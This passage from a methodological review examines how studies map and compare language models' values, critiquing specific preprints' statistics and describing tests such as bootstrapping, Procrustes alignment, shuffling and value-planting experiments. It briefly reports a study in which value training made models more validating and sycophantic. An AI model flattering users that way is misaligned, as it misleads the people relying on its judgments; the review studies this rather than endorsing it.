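The same distances show that the closed models can't all be close together. Doubao is 0.536 from the average and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from it, so the two must be at least 0.969 apart, whichever directions they lie in. That is at least twice the largest gap between countries. By the same argument, at least 13 of the 66 pairs among the 12 closed models must be more than 0.484 apart. The true number could be much higher, because two models at equal distances from the average can still lie on opposite sides of it.

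Zhang and colleagues also cite the clusters as evidence, because most frontier models are closest to the Dynamic Challenger. Nine of the 12 closed models are, but six of those nine are OpenAI's GPT models. The other six closed models split evenly between that cluster and the Conventional Authority, and only one of the ten open models in the table is closest to the Dynamic Challenger. One could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's models resemble one another and the rest vary. A model's nearest cluster may also describe it poorly. The table assigns Doubao to the Conventional Authority, whose members score near zero on stimulation, but stimulation is Doubao's second-highest value.

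The evidence on steadiness is no clearer. The text describes the closed models as the most tightly packed, but the table gives them a mean dispersion of 0.159, compared with 0.110 for the open models. The two Claude models have by far the largest dispersions, but the closed models' median is also higher, at 0.138 compared with 0.081. The table's averages are correct for the open models but wrong for the closed ones. The 12 closed entries have a mean dispersion of 0.186, not 0.159, and a mean distance from people of 0.949, not 0.984. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6 gives 0.159 and 0.980, so the printed averages may predate that model's addition to the table.

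The researchers acknowledge that the open models have lower dispersion, but reply that these models' distances from people vary, from 0.410 to 1.146. That reply addresses agreement between models rather than steadiness within a model. It also fails as a point about agreement, because the closed models' distances cover a wider range, from 0.536 to 1.505.

Dispersion in the table is the size of an ellipse around a model's dots on the UMAP plane, where areas are unreliable. In the original ten dimensions, 11 of the 21 models counted in the text vary less than the least varied country. The other ten vary at least as much as that country, which is surprising because a country's variance comes from thousands of people, while a model's comes from one system answering in different contexts. The comparable human figure would be how much one person's answers change over 625 contexts, which nobody has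 measured.

Distances on the UMAP plane also conflict with distances in the ten dimensions. The preprint reports both for five GPT models:

| Model | Distance from the human average, ten dimensions | Distance from the human centre, UMAP plane |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 5.275 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 | 3.876 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.027 | 4.823 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.066 | 5.032 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.138 | 4.728 |

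GPT-4o is the closest of the five models to people in ten dimensions but the furthest on the two-dimensional plane. This undermines the study's conclusions about training, which rely on UMAP distances and angles. The distances also don't rise steadily across the largest untuned Qwen models of four successive generations (6.1, 3.1, 6.4 and 3.9), although Zhang and colleagues describe later Qwen models as moving progressively further from people. GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-5.2 are almost equally far from the human centre, at 4.818 and 4.834.

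The gap between models and people in the UMAP picture may also depend on how the researchers fitted it. The methods section refers readers to a supplement for the settings, but the posted appendix doesn't give them. If the team fitted UMAP to models and people together, most of a dot's nearest neighbours would probably be the same model's other dots, since each model has 625. UMAP would then tend to draw every model as a separate island, even if it was close to people. If the team instead added models to a finished human map, as the text suggests, the usual procedure would tend to place them among the respondents. The picture looks more like the result of fitting them together.

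### Why the models may look further away than they are

Zhang and colleagues computed the 91.9% figure in ten dimensions, so it avoids the problems of UMAP. But it still depends on whether they measured models and people in the same way, and there are several reasons to doubt that they did.

People answered the WVS without any of the 625 contexts, and the preprint shows that contexts change the scores. Prompts about social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and prompts about hierarchy affected six, with power, stimulation and hedonism changing most. The contexts could therefore have increased or reduced the measured distance between models and people. Strong pressure tended to lower achievement, hedonism and stimulation, so a model with a high stimulation score might be even further from people without the contexts. The team also measured each model under a neutral prompt,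 which would allow a fairer comparison with people.

The scoring formulas differ as well. A model's score is a sum with plus and minus signs, while a person's is a plain average of answers scaled from 0 to 1. On the two tradition questions again, a model that answered 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.8, while a person who gave the same answers would score 0.5, or 0.9 if the researchers had already reversed the second question. A sum over dozens of questions would also be far larger than an average, so another step must put the two on one scale, but the preprint doesn't describe it. The released code may treat models and people alike, but the printed formulas would separate them even if they gave identical answers.

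Differences in how respondents use the rating scale could account for much of the shift, since neither formula subtracts a respondent's own mean. A model with the same priorities as the average person that scored every value 0.3 higher would be 0.3 × √10 = 0.949 away, which happens to equal the recomputed average for the closed models. *Knowing But Not Doing* found this pattern in a smaller comparison of ten models with 47 people, where PCA separated the two groups mainly because the models gave higher scores overall. The average human and model profiles were otherwise very similar.

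The question labels cast doubt on which values make up the supposed core. All five labelling models linked the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, although benevolence seems a much better fit. A model that calls friends very important therefore scores higher on stimulation, as if it sought excitement. Stimulation is among the top three values for 11 of the 12 closed models in the preprint. But in *Knowing But Not Doing*, most models showed minimal preference for it, and most of the 44 models in a test described earlier put benevolence, security and self-direction first. The studies tested different models, but the models probably don't differ enough to explain these conflicting results. The same labels apply to people's answers, so mislabelling alone doesn't create a gap between people and models. However, being "closest to the Dynamic Challenger" may be weak evidence that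 a model values novelty or power.

### Preferences that become more alike

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied agreement among models without using rating scales. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models saw each pair in both orders, and in most experiments answered each prompt ten times. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the team's software chose pairs likely to be informative, mainly those whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had been in few comparisons so far.

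The team fitted a version of the choice formula introduced earlier, in which each outcome has an average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Each model's profile is its list of 500 average utilities. Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of profiles and found that models with higher scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, had more similar profiles. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and the differences between their utilities shrank as scores rose. They suggest that overlapping training text is the cause, but they don't test this.

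Better models also made more consistent choices. The chance that a model's preferences among three random outcomes formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) fell below 1% for the largest models.

That result could also explain the convergence, because unreliable scores weaken correlations, as with the short and long answers discussed earlier. Two models with identical preferences would correlate at about 0.3 if their fitted utilities each had a reliability of 0.3, and at about 0.9 if the reliability were 0.9. To separate the two explanations, one could fit each model's utilities separately on two halves of its choices, then correct the similarities between models for how well the halves agree.

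The choice of outcomes also makes agreement likely. Almost anyone would prefer a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike, so models that understand both options should agree. Small models may misread an outcome or choose at random, so some of the convergence probably comes from better comprehension. Similar answers on outcomes that divide people would be better evidence about values. Mazeika and colleagues didn't ask people about the 500 outcomes, so the study can't show whether models agree with each other more than people would.

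Another objection is that models often choose by an option's letter rather than its content. On close pairs, GPT-4o tends to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues reply that this is how a model expresses indifference when the prompt demands a choice. They average over both orders of the options, so a model that always picks A is recorded as having a 50% preference. The habit is also rarer in more capable models. Their reply is reasonable for a model that has clear preferences on other pairs. But a model with a slight preference and a strong habit of picking A would also come out at 50%, and if a small model does this on most pairs, its utilities are largely noise.

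To check that wording didn't drive the results, the team varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions inside long programming tasks. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. But the team ran these tests only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and compared the results with random utilities. Some outcomes were as unequal as a kayak and an asteroid strike, so a model would do much better than random even if its views on contested matters shifted a lot.

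The study's best-known result concerns the value of lives. The team fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country and calculated how many lives in one country equal one in another. GPT-4o appeared to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such ratios can exaggerate small preferences. If two curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (b₂ − b₁)/a. With a hypothetical slope of 0.2, a difference of only 0.46 in b gives a ratio of ten. If each outcome's utility had a variance of 1, that difference would mean choosing one country over the other about 63% of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. A tenfold rate may therefore reflect a modest preference, repeated over many comparisons and combined with a very flat curve, rather than a willingness to accept ten deaths to prevent one, though even a modest preference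 would be a bias worth correcting.

### A political map with simulated politicians

Mazeika and colleagues also used utilities for 150 American policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, to compare models with political figures. They had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulate the answers of more than 30 politicians and party averages, then ran PCA on the simulated politicians and the language models together. The first axis ran from left to right politically, and the language models formed a tight group. They describe this as consistent with earlier reports that models lean left.

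The politicians' positions show how Llama portrays them. Its portrayals of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. When models play roles, they tend to exaggerate the differences between people, as GPT-4o did with the political personas described earlier. If Llama spread the politicians too far apart, the models themselves would look closer together by comparison.

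PCA adds to this effect because the exaggerated politicians will largely determine the axes. Language models that differ on questions unrelated to the American party divide could then appear in almost the same place. Running PCA on the language models alone, or reporting the distances between them over all 150 proposals, would show how much they differ.

The team deliberately moved one model on the map, Llama 3.1 8B, by training it on about 10,000 questions to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its position on the map shifted away from the original bias. The same Llama 3.3 70B simulated both the citizens and the politicians, so this isn't evidence that the trained model agrees with real Americans. But it shows that a fairly small amount of training can move a model out of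 the group. Today's models may therefore share values more because their developers made similar choices than because scale makes it inevitable.

### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that models share values comes from studies of general values. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the Schwartz profiles of most pairs of models correlated above 0.85. Gemini was the exception, averaging 0.70. On 3,000 everyday dilemmas, every pair correlated at 0.99 or higher, while the 47 human participants differed substantially from one another. The correlations on dilemmas probably compare each model's totals, so two models could choose different actions in many individual dilemmas and still correlate at 0.99 if they favour each value about equally often overall.

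*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used a much larger human sample, comparing the responses of 21 models with the preferences of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India on the same prompts. All 21 models leaned towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the Inglehart-Welzel axes, while people's preferences varied widely, even within the United States. Drawing several responses from one model also didn't cover the range of what people want, which is evidence that responses vary little within each model as well as between models.

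Two groups can lean the same way on two axes and still differ greatly. The people in the study also chose among responses, while the models wrote them. A person with religious views may prefer a secular answer from a chatbot, so these preferences don't directly measure people's own values.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares models with people more directly. Four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 101 WVS questions in seven languages, and the study compares their answers for each of 13 countries with those of respondents there. This shows how far a model is from Egyptians or Mexicans, rather than from a global average that few people resemble. But the 21,008 responses work out to one answer per question for each country and each of 16 combinations of model and prompt, so the study can't show whether a model would give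 the same answer if asked again.

Evidence against a single set of values comes mostly from questions that force a choice between two good things. *Stress testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, a 2025 study by a different Zhang and colleagues, contains 43,960 questions, each of which lets a model favour one of two values. Its 3,302 values, such as "dramatic craft" and "copyright respect", are much more specific than Schwartz's. The models differed, which is compatible with high agreement on general questionnaires because ratings can hide which value a model puts first when it has to choose. Similarly, the disputes about Taiwan and Xinjiang in the previous section separated models because agreement on general principles doesn't settle them.

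However, some of these differences may not be lasting traits. *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, used the same data to rank each model's values and tested whether the rankings predicted how the model would behave in new situations. They sometimes did, but not consistently.

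## Which tests show whether a pattern belongs to the models or to the method?

No single test can show whether a pattern belongs to the models or to the method, because an artefact can enter at any step, from choosing the questions to drawing the map. A researcher can check a step by changing it, keeping the models the same, and seeing whether the pattern remains. A pattern that remains after every change probably belongs to the models, but it may reflect their style rather than their values. To test whether it reflects values, a researcher has to change a model's values on purpose or use the map to predict behaviour on a new task.

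The order of the tests matters because there is little point in interpreting a position that changes with every rerun. *STONIC* (2026), a proposed procedure for measuring models' values, starts with reliability and coverage. It then checks whether results carry over when the same items appear in another format, and only after that considers combining formats.

### Changing the questions

The simplest check is to split the questions at random into two halves, draw a map from each, and compare the maps. The bootstrap gives more detail. The researcher draws 100 questions at random with replacement from a list of 100, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and makes a new map. After 1,000 repeats, each model has 1,000 positions. A region that covers 95% of them shows how much the model's position depends on which questions were on the list.

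The maps need to have the same orientation before anyone compares them. In the earlier rectangle of four models, the dots were at A (3, −1), B (−3, −1), C (3, 1) and D (−3, 1). A new map might put them at (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Every dot is then 4.47 units from its old place, even though a quarter turn makes the two maps identical.

Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one map to match another as closely as possible. The researcher centres both maps on zero and writes them as tables X and Y, with one row per model. The best rotation or reflection, Q, minimises the sum of squared distances between matching dots, ‖X − YQ‖². To find it, the researcher uses singular value decomposition to write YᵀX as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ is diagonal. Q is then UVᵀ. Any distance that remains after alignment is a real disagreement between the maps. Some versions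 also stretch or shrink one map, which would hide a change in how far apart the models are.

A map that relies on a specially trained encoder, such as UniVaR, needs a stricter bootstrap test, because retraining the encoder could move the points even if the questions stayed the same. *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Learned Feature Embeddings* (2022) describes a test that trains a new encoder on each resampled dataset, aligns the resulting maps, and draws a confidence region for each item that was not in the training data.

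Bootstrap regions can be too small. *Confidence Sets for Multidimensional Scaling* (Vishwanath and Arias-Castro, 2025) reports that this seems to be true of an earlier method that resampled the data behind the distances. The paper's own method, demonstrated on noisy distances between 30 US cities, resamples the errors in the distances instead. Its regions cover all the points at once with a chosen probability, whereas if thirty points each had a separate 90% region, about three would fall outside their regions on average. The proofs assume that errors in different distances are independent, but on a value map, the distances from model A to models B and C both contain the errors in A's answers. Resampling questions keeps those errors together, so it is probably the better choice for value maps, but the resulting regions are best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

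Resampling also can't show how models would answer a different kind of question. To check the effect of wording, *Knowing But Not Doing* had five language models rewrite its prompts. Models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately with the wording, while their decisions in value-guided tasks hardly changed. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* rewrites questionnaire items so that the trait they measure is less obvious. Otherwise, a model may answer several items alike just because they are all recognisably about tradition.

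### Changing the encoder and the topic

A researcher can test the encoder by repeating the analysis with another one and correlating the two tables of distances between models. Helm, Ohata and Priebe tried three other encoders and four other measures of distance. As described earlier, two of the encoders failed on the models with a subtle preference for natural, time-tested approaches. All four distance measures worked, so changing only the distance measure would not have revealed the problem.

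Changing the scorer is the equivalent test for named values. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared models' own questionnaire ratings with GPT-4o's scores for their answers and found within-model correlations that averaged 0.874. A map depends on the two scorers agreeing about how models compare, such as which of two models puts more weight on tradition, but a correlation within one model shows only that they agree on which items that model rates highly.

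A non-value control uses the same models and encoder but with questions unrelated to values, such as questions about recipes. UniVaR's accuracy fell sharply in such a test. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues ran a similar test on models with a known difference. They fine-tuned 50 copies of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, 25 of them on data that included varying amounts of material about politics and government. They then mapped the copies and found the direction that best separated those 25 from the rest. With ten political questions, a copy's position along this direction had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.42 with its amount of political training data, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With ten questions on unrelated topics, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

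Fifty unrelated questions separated the two kinds of copy about as well as ten political ones. So a value map isn't discredited just because control questions also separate the models somewhat. Comparing the distances between models on the value questions with those on the control questions is more informative. If models are the same distances apart on questions about euthanasia as on questions about soup, the value questions have added very little, and the map mostly reflects general habits or shared ancestry.

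### Checking the drawing

For a PCA map, the share of variance on the plotted axes shows how much the picture leaves out. For MDS, the usual figure is stress, here divided by the size of the original distances so that it doesn't depend on the units:

stress = √[Σ (drawn distance − original distance)² / Σ (original distance)²]

Suppose four models are all 1 unit apart. The best flat drawing is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, and its stress is 0.17. Two pairs look 41% farther apart than the other four, although all six distances are equal. Stress tends to rise with the number of models, so it is better to compare a drawing's stress with that of shuffled data than with a fixed limit.

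A plot of map distance against original distance, with one dot per pair of models, shows where the errors are. Twenty models give 190 dots, which should form a narrow rising band. If a dot falls far below the band, the two models are much less alike than they look on the map.

For t-SNE and UMAP, which mainly preserve neighbours, a common score is trustworthiness. The documentation for scikit-learn's *trustworthiness* function, part of a popular Python library, defines it as

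T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ max(0, r(i, j) − k)

Here n is the number of models, and the second sum covers the k nearest neighbours of model i on the map. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j was i's nearest neighbour in the original data, 2 if it was the second nearest, and so on. With five models and k = 1, the fraction in front of the sums is 1/15. If four models keep their true nearest neighbour and the fifth appears next to the model that was originally farthest from it, the rank is 4, the penalty is 3 and T is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. For k = 1, a random arrangement scores about 0.5 on average, so 0.8 is only about 60% of the way from random to perfect.

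Trustworthiness uses only the ranks of distances, so a t-SNE map that makes barely separated groups look far apart can still score 1. The score also needs to be stable across runs. A researcher can redraw the map with many random seeds and several neighbour counts, then report how often each pair of models falls in the same cluster.

### Could chance produce the groups?

To test whether a pattern belongs to the models or to the method, the researcher randomly shuffles the model labels separately for each question. This preserves each question's mix of answers but removes any consistent profile a model had across questions. After each shuffle, the researcher repeats the whole analysis, including the projection, and measures how strongly the models group, for example with the silhouette score. If b out of N shuffles produce grouping at least as strong as in the real data, the p-value is (b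 + 1)/(N + 1). With 999 shuffles and b = 4, it is 0.005.

A low p-value in a shuffling test shows that the models differ consistently in some way. Either a habit of writing long lists or a preference for tradition could produce a low p-value, because shuffling removes both patterns. The test also can't show that the models form separate groups, because models spread evenly along one gradient would also produce a low p-value.

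Testing a claim about countries or developers requires a different shuffle, which keeps each model's answers together and reassigns the group labels. The number of possible assignments limits how small the p-value can be. With three models from each of two countries, there are only ten ways to divide them, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Closely related models should also get the same label in each shuffle, since six versions of GPT aren't six independent examples of an American model.

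A pattern can pass a shuffling test and still be weak. Helm, Ohata and Priebe estimated a division of questions from their data. It matched the intended division only loosely, yet the p-value was below 0.001 in all three experiments.

### Do distances between languages follow culture?

Shuffling can also help to separate culture from language on a map such as UniVaR's. The researcher needs three tables for the same languages: their distances on the map (M), the cultural distances between the populations that speak them (C), and how distantly the languages are related (L). The researcher should compute M from the original vectors, because UMAP distorts distances.

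A Mantel test correlates the matching entries of two tables. It then shuffles the names of the languages in one table, moving each row together with its column, to see how often chance gives a correlation as high. The partial version first removes what the third table can explain:

r(MC·L) = [r(MC) − r(ML) × r(CL)] / √[(1 − r(ML)²)(1 − r(CL)²)]

Suppose map distance correlates at 0.5 with cultural distance and at 0.6 with language distance, and cultural and language distance correlate with each other at 0.7. Controlling for language distance reduces the correlation between map distance and cultural distance to (0.5 − 0.42)/0.571, or 0.14, which removes most of the apparent link with culture.

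Even the remaining correlation of 0.14 might be spurious, because the test removes only what the language table measures. Suppose culture has no effect of its own, so that the first correlation is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The partial correlation would then be zero with a perfect measure of relatedness, but 0.18 with a measure whose reliability is 0.7. Many measures also treat all languages from different families as equally unrelated, so they can't account for translation errors that Chinese, Japanese and Korean might share. Accounting for those errors would require a separate table.

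The p-value can also be too low. Neighbouring countries often resemble one another in both culture and language, so the real tables contain regional blocks. Shuffling breaks up the blocks in one table, which makes a close match by chance look rarer than it is. The test then finds too many false links. No one seems to have published a partial Mantel test of a value map.

### Planting a value

One test is to tune one copy of a model to give security less priority, and another to write in bulleted lists without changing its priorities. On a map of values, the first copy should move away from security and the second should stay where it was. The UniVaR paper reports an experiment similar to the first half of this test with Phi-2, but the training changed the model's wording along with its values. No published value map seems to have passed both halves.

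In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) come closest, although they tested behaviour and didn't draw a map. They wrote 594 descriptions of Schwartz's ten values and recorded how three open models rated them from 1 to 6. For each value, they trained a copy of each model to give that value's descriptions a 1 and all the others their usual ratings. They also trained a control copy on the same prompts with no ratings changed. Since every training answer was a single number, the copies had little opportunity to learn a new writing style.

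The copies then judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o had labelled each post with a value and the verdicts that someone who cared more or less about it would give. In one post, the writer refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that cares less about security should be readier to blame the writer. The researchers scored how far each copy's probabilities moved towards the expected verdict, compared with the control:

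| Value rated down | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.64 | 12.35 | 60.66 |
| Achievement | 13.66 | 19.21 | 39.58 |
| Self-direction | 12.51 | 25.62 | 8.72 |
| Universalism | 3.62 | 8.17 | 14.55 |
| Benevolence | 3.48 | 9.04 | 13.98 |
| Power | −0.87 | 7.43 | 5.35 |
| Conformity | −3.58 | −2.39 | −3.04 |
| Weighted average | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

Most values moved in the expected direction, so questionnaire ratings can carry over to an unfamiliar task. The scores may be somewhat generous, because the weights give half credit to the remaining verdict, usually the neutral one, so a copy that only became less willing to take sides would gain points. The failure on conformity also complicates the interpretation of maps. If a copy trained to rate conformity low doesn't move on a map of free-text answers, the map may be insensitive, or the training may never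 have changed the model's free-text answers.

Training one value into a model also tends to change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained 15 values, such as honesty, humour and privacy, into eight open models. Related values changed too, and sometimes contrasting ones. All 15 values made the models more validating and sycophantic, and their language more human-like. A map that recorded only this change of tone would still show every trained copy moving, so the direction of movement is better evidence than the distance. The distance may also depend on the number of training examples, which ranged from 637 for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

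A style-only copy is necessary whether the model is fine-tuned or instructed in the prompt, because both methods can affect style. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used prompts when it compared an automatic value labeller with 3,060 human ratings, because fine-tuning might have left stylistic clues for the labeller. But Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* that models told to prioritise a value wrote less varied replies.

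Prediction can test a map without changing any model. The researcher leaves out one model's answers to a new set of dilemmas and predicts them from the answers of the models nearest to it on the map. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues did this for a single question about Ronald Fisher, with versions of one model. For a value map, the predictions should be more accurate than both the average of all the other models and the average of models from the same developer. If they are no more accurate than the same-developer average, the map predicts a model's answers no better than the developer's name does.

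### Evidence from inside the network

Han and colleagues also looked for Schwartz's ten values in the activations of three small open models. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They collected replies to 26,334 real user requests and had GPT-4o-mini mark those that expressed a given value. They then subtracted the average activations of the other replies from those of the marked replies to get a direction for that value. They did this with and without a prompt to prioritise the value, and kept the direction common to both.

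In Qwen2.5-7B, PCA of the ten common directions put 72.5% of the variance on two axes. If the directions were at right angles and equally long, two axes would hold only 22%, because the variance would spread evenly over nine axes. On the plot, the values cluster roughly by Schwartz's four broad groups, which include conservation and self-enhancement.

To test the order, the researchers aligned the ten points with Schwartz's circle by a Procrustes method that also allows rescaling. They compared the fit with that of random directions and of shuffled value names, where 1 is a perfect fit:

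| Model | Value directions | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

The order fits better than shuffled names in every model, but it clearly beats random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. Using the four broad groups raises the fit to 0.60 to 0.71, but random directions then reach 0.53 to 0.56, because four points are easy to align with almost anything.

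The directions affect behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B's English questionnaire ratings for a value rose by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale when the matching direction, found without a value prompt, was added to the model's activations. This makes it more plausible that a model's values are related to one another, which would help justify Schwartz's names for the axes of a map.

This picture doesn't show how two models compare. Each dot is a value inside one model, and the activations of two models have different coordinates, often with different numbers of dimensions. Even if the ten values had the same arrangement in two models, one model might usually favour security and the other self-direction. The arrangement shows which values the network represents as similar, and a model could learn that from human writing about values without sharing the writers' priorities.

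### Reading an invented map

Suppose 24 models, four from each of six developers, answer 120 value questions in English. A general encoder turns the answers into vectors, and PCA draws the map. The eight models from developers P and Q are on the right and the other 16 on the left. The researcher labels the right side "tradition" after reading some of the answers, then runs these tests:

| Test | Result |
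|---|---|
| Resample the questions | The eight models stay on the right in 98% of maps, but vertical positions overlap |
| Use a second encoder | The two tables of distances correlate at 0.81 |
| Variance on the first three axes | 41%, 6% and 6% |
| Shuffle labels within questions | None of 999 shuffles shows equally strong grouping |
| Reassign whole developers | P and Q are the most distinct of the 15 possible pairs |
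| Ask about cooking and travel | The same eight separate, and distances correlate at 0.78 with the value map |
| Tune a left-hand model towards tradition | It moves 0.2 units to the right |
| Tune the same model to write bulleted lists | It moves 2.0 units to the right, and the gap between the groups is 2.4 |
| Predict choices in new dilemmas | The average error is 0.24, compared with 0.23 for the average of the other models |

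The horizontal split passes the first four tests, so it is a real difference between the models. Readers should ignore the vertical axis, because it is no stronger than the third axis, which the plot doesn't show. The evidence that the split follows developers is weaker. One pair in 15 gives a p-value of 0.067, and only if the researcher named P and Q before seeing the map.

The label "tradition" fails because the same models separate when they discuss cooking, a change of format moves a model ten times as far on the map as a change of values, and the map can't predict choices. The eight models probably just format their answers differently. The researcher could check this by asking all 24 models to choose between two actions without explaining why, then redrawing the map from their choices. If the eight still stand apart, formatting can't be the reason.
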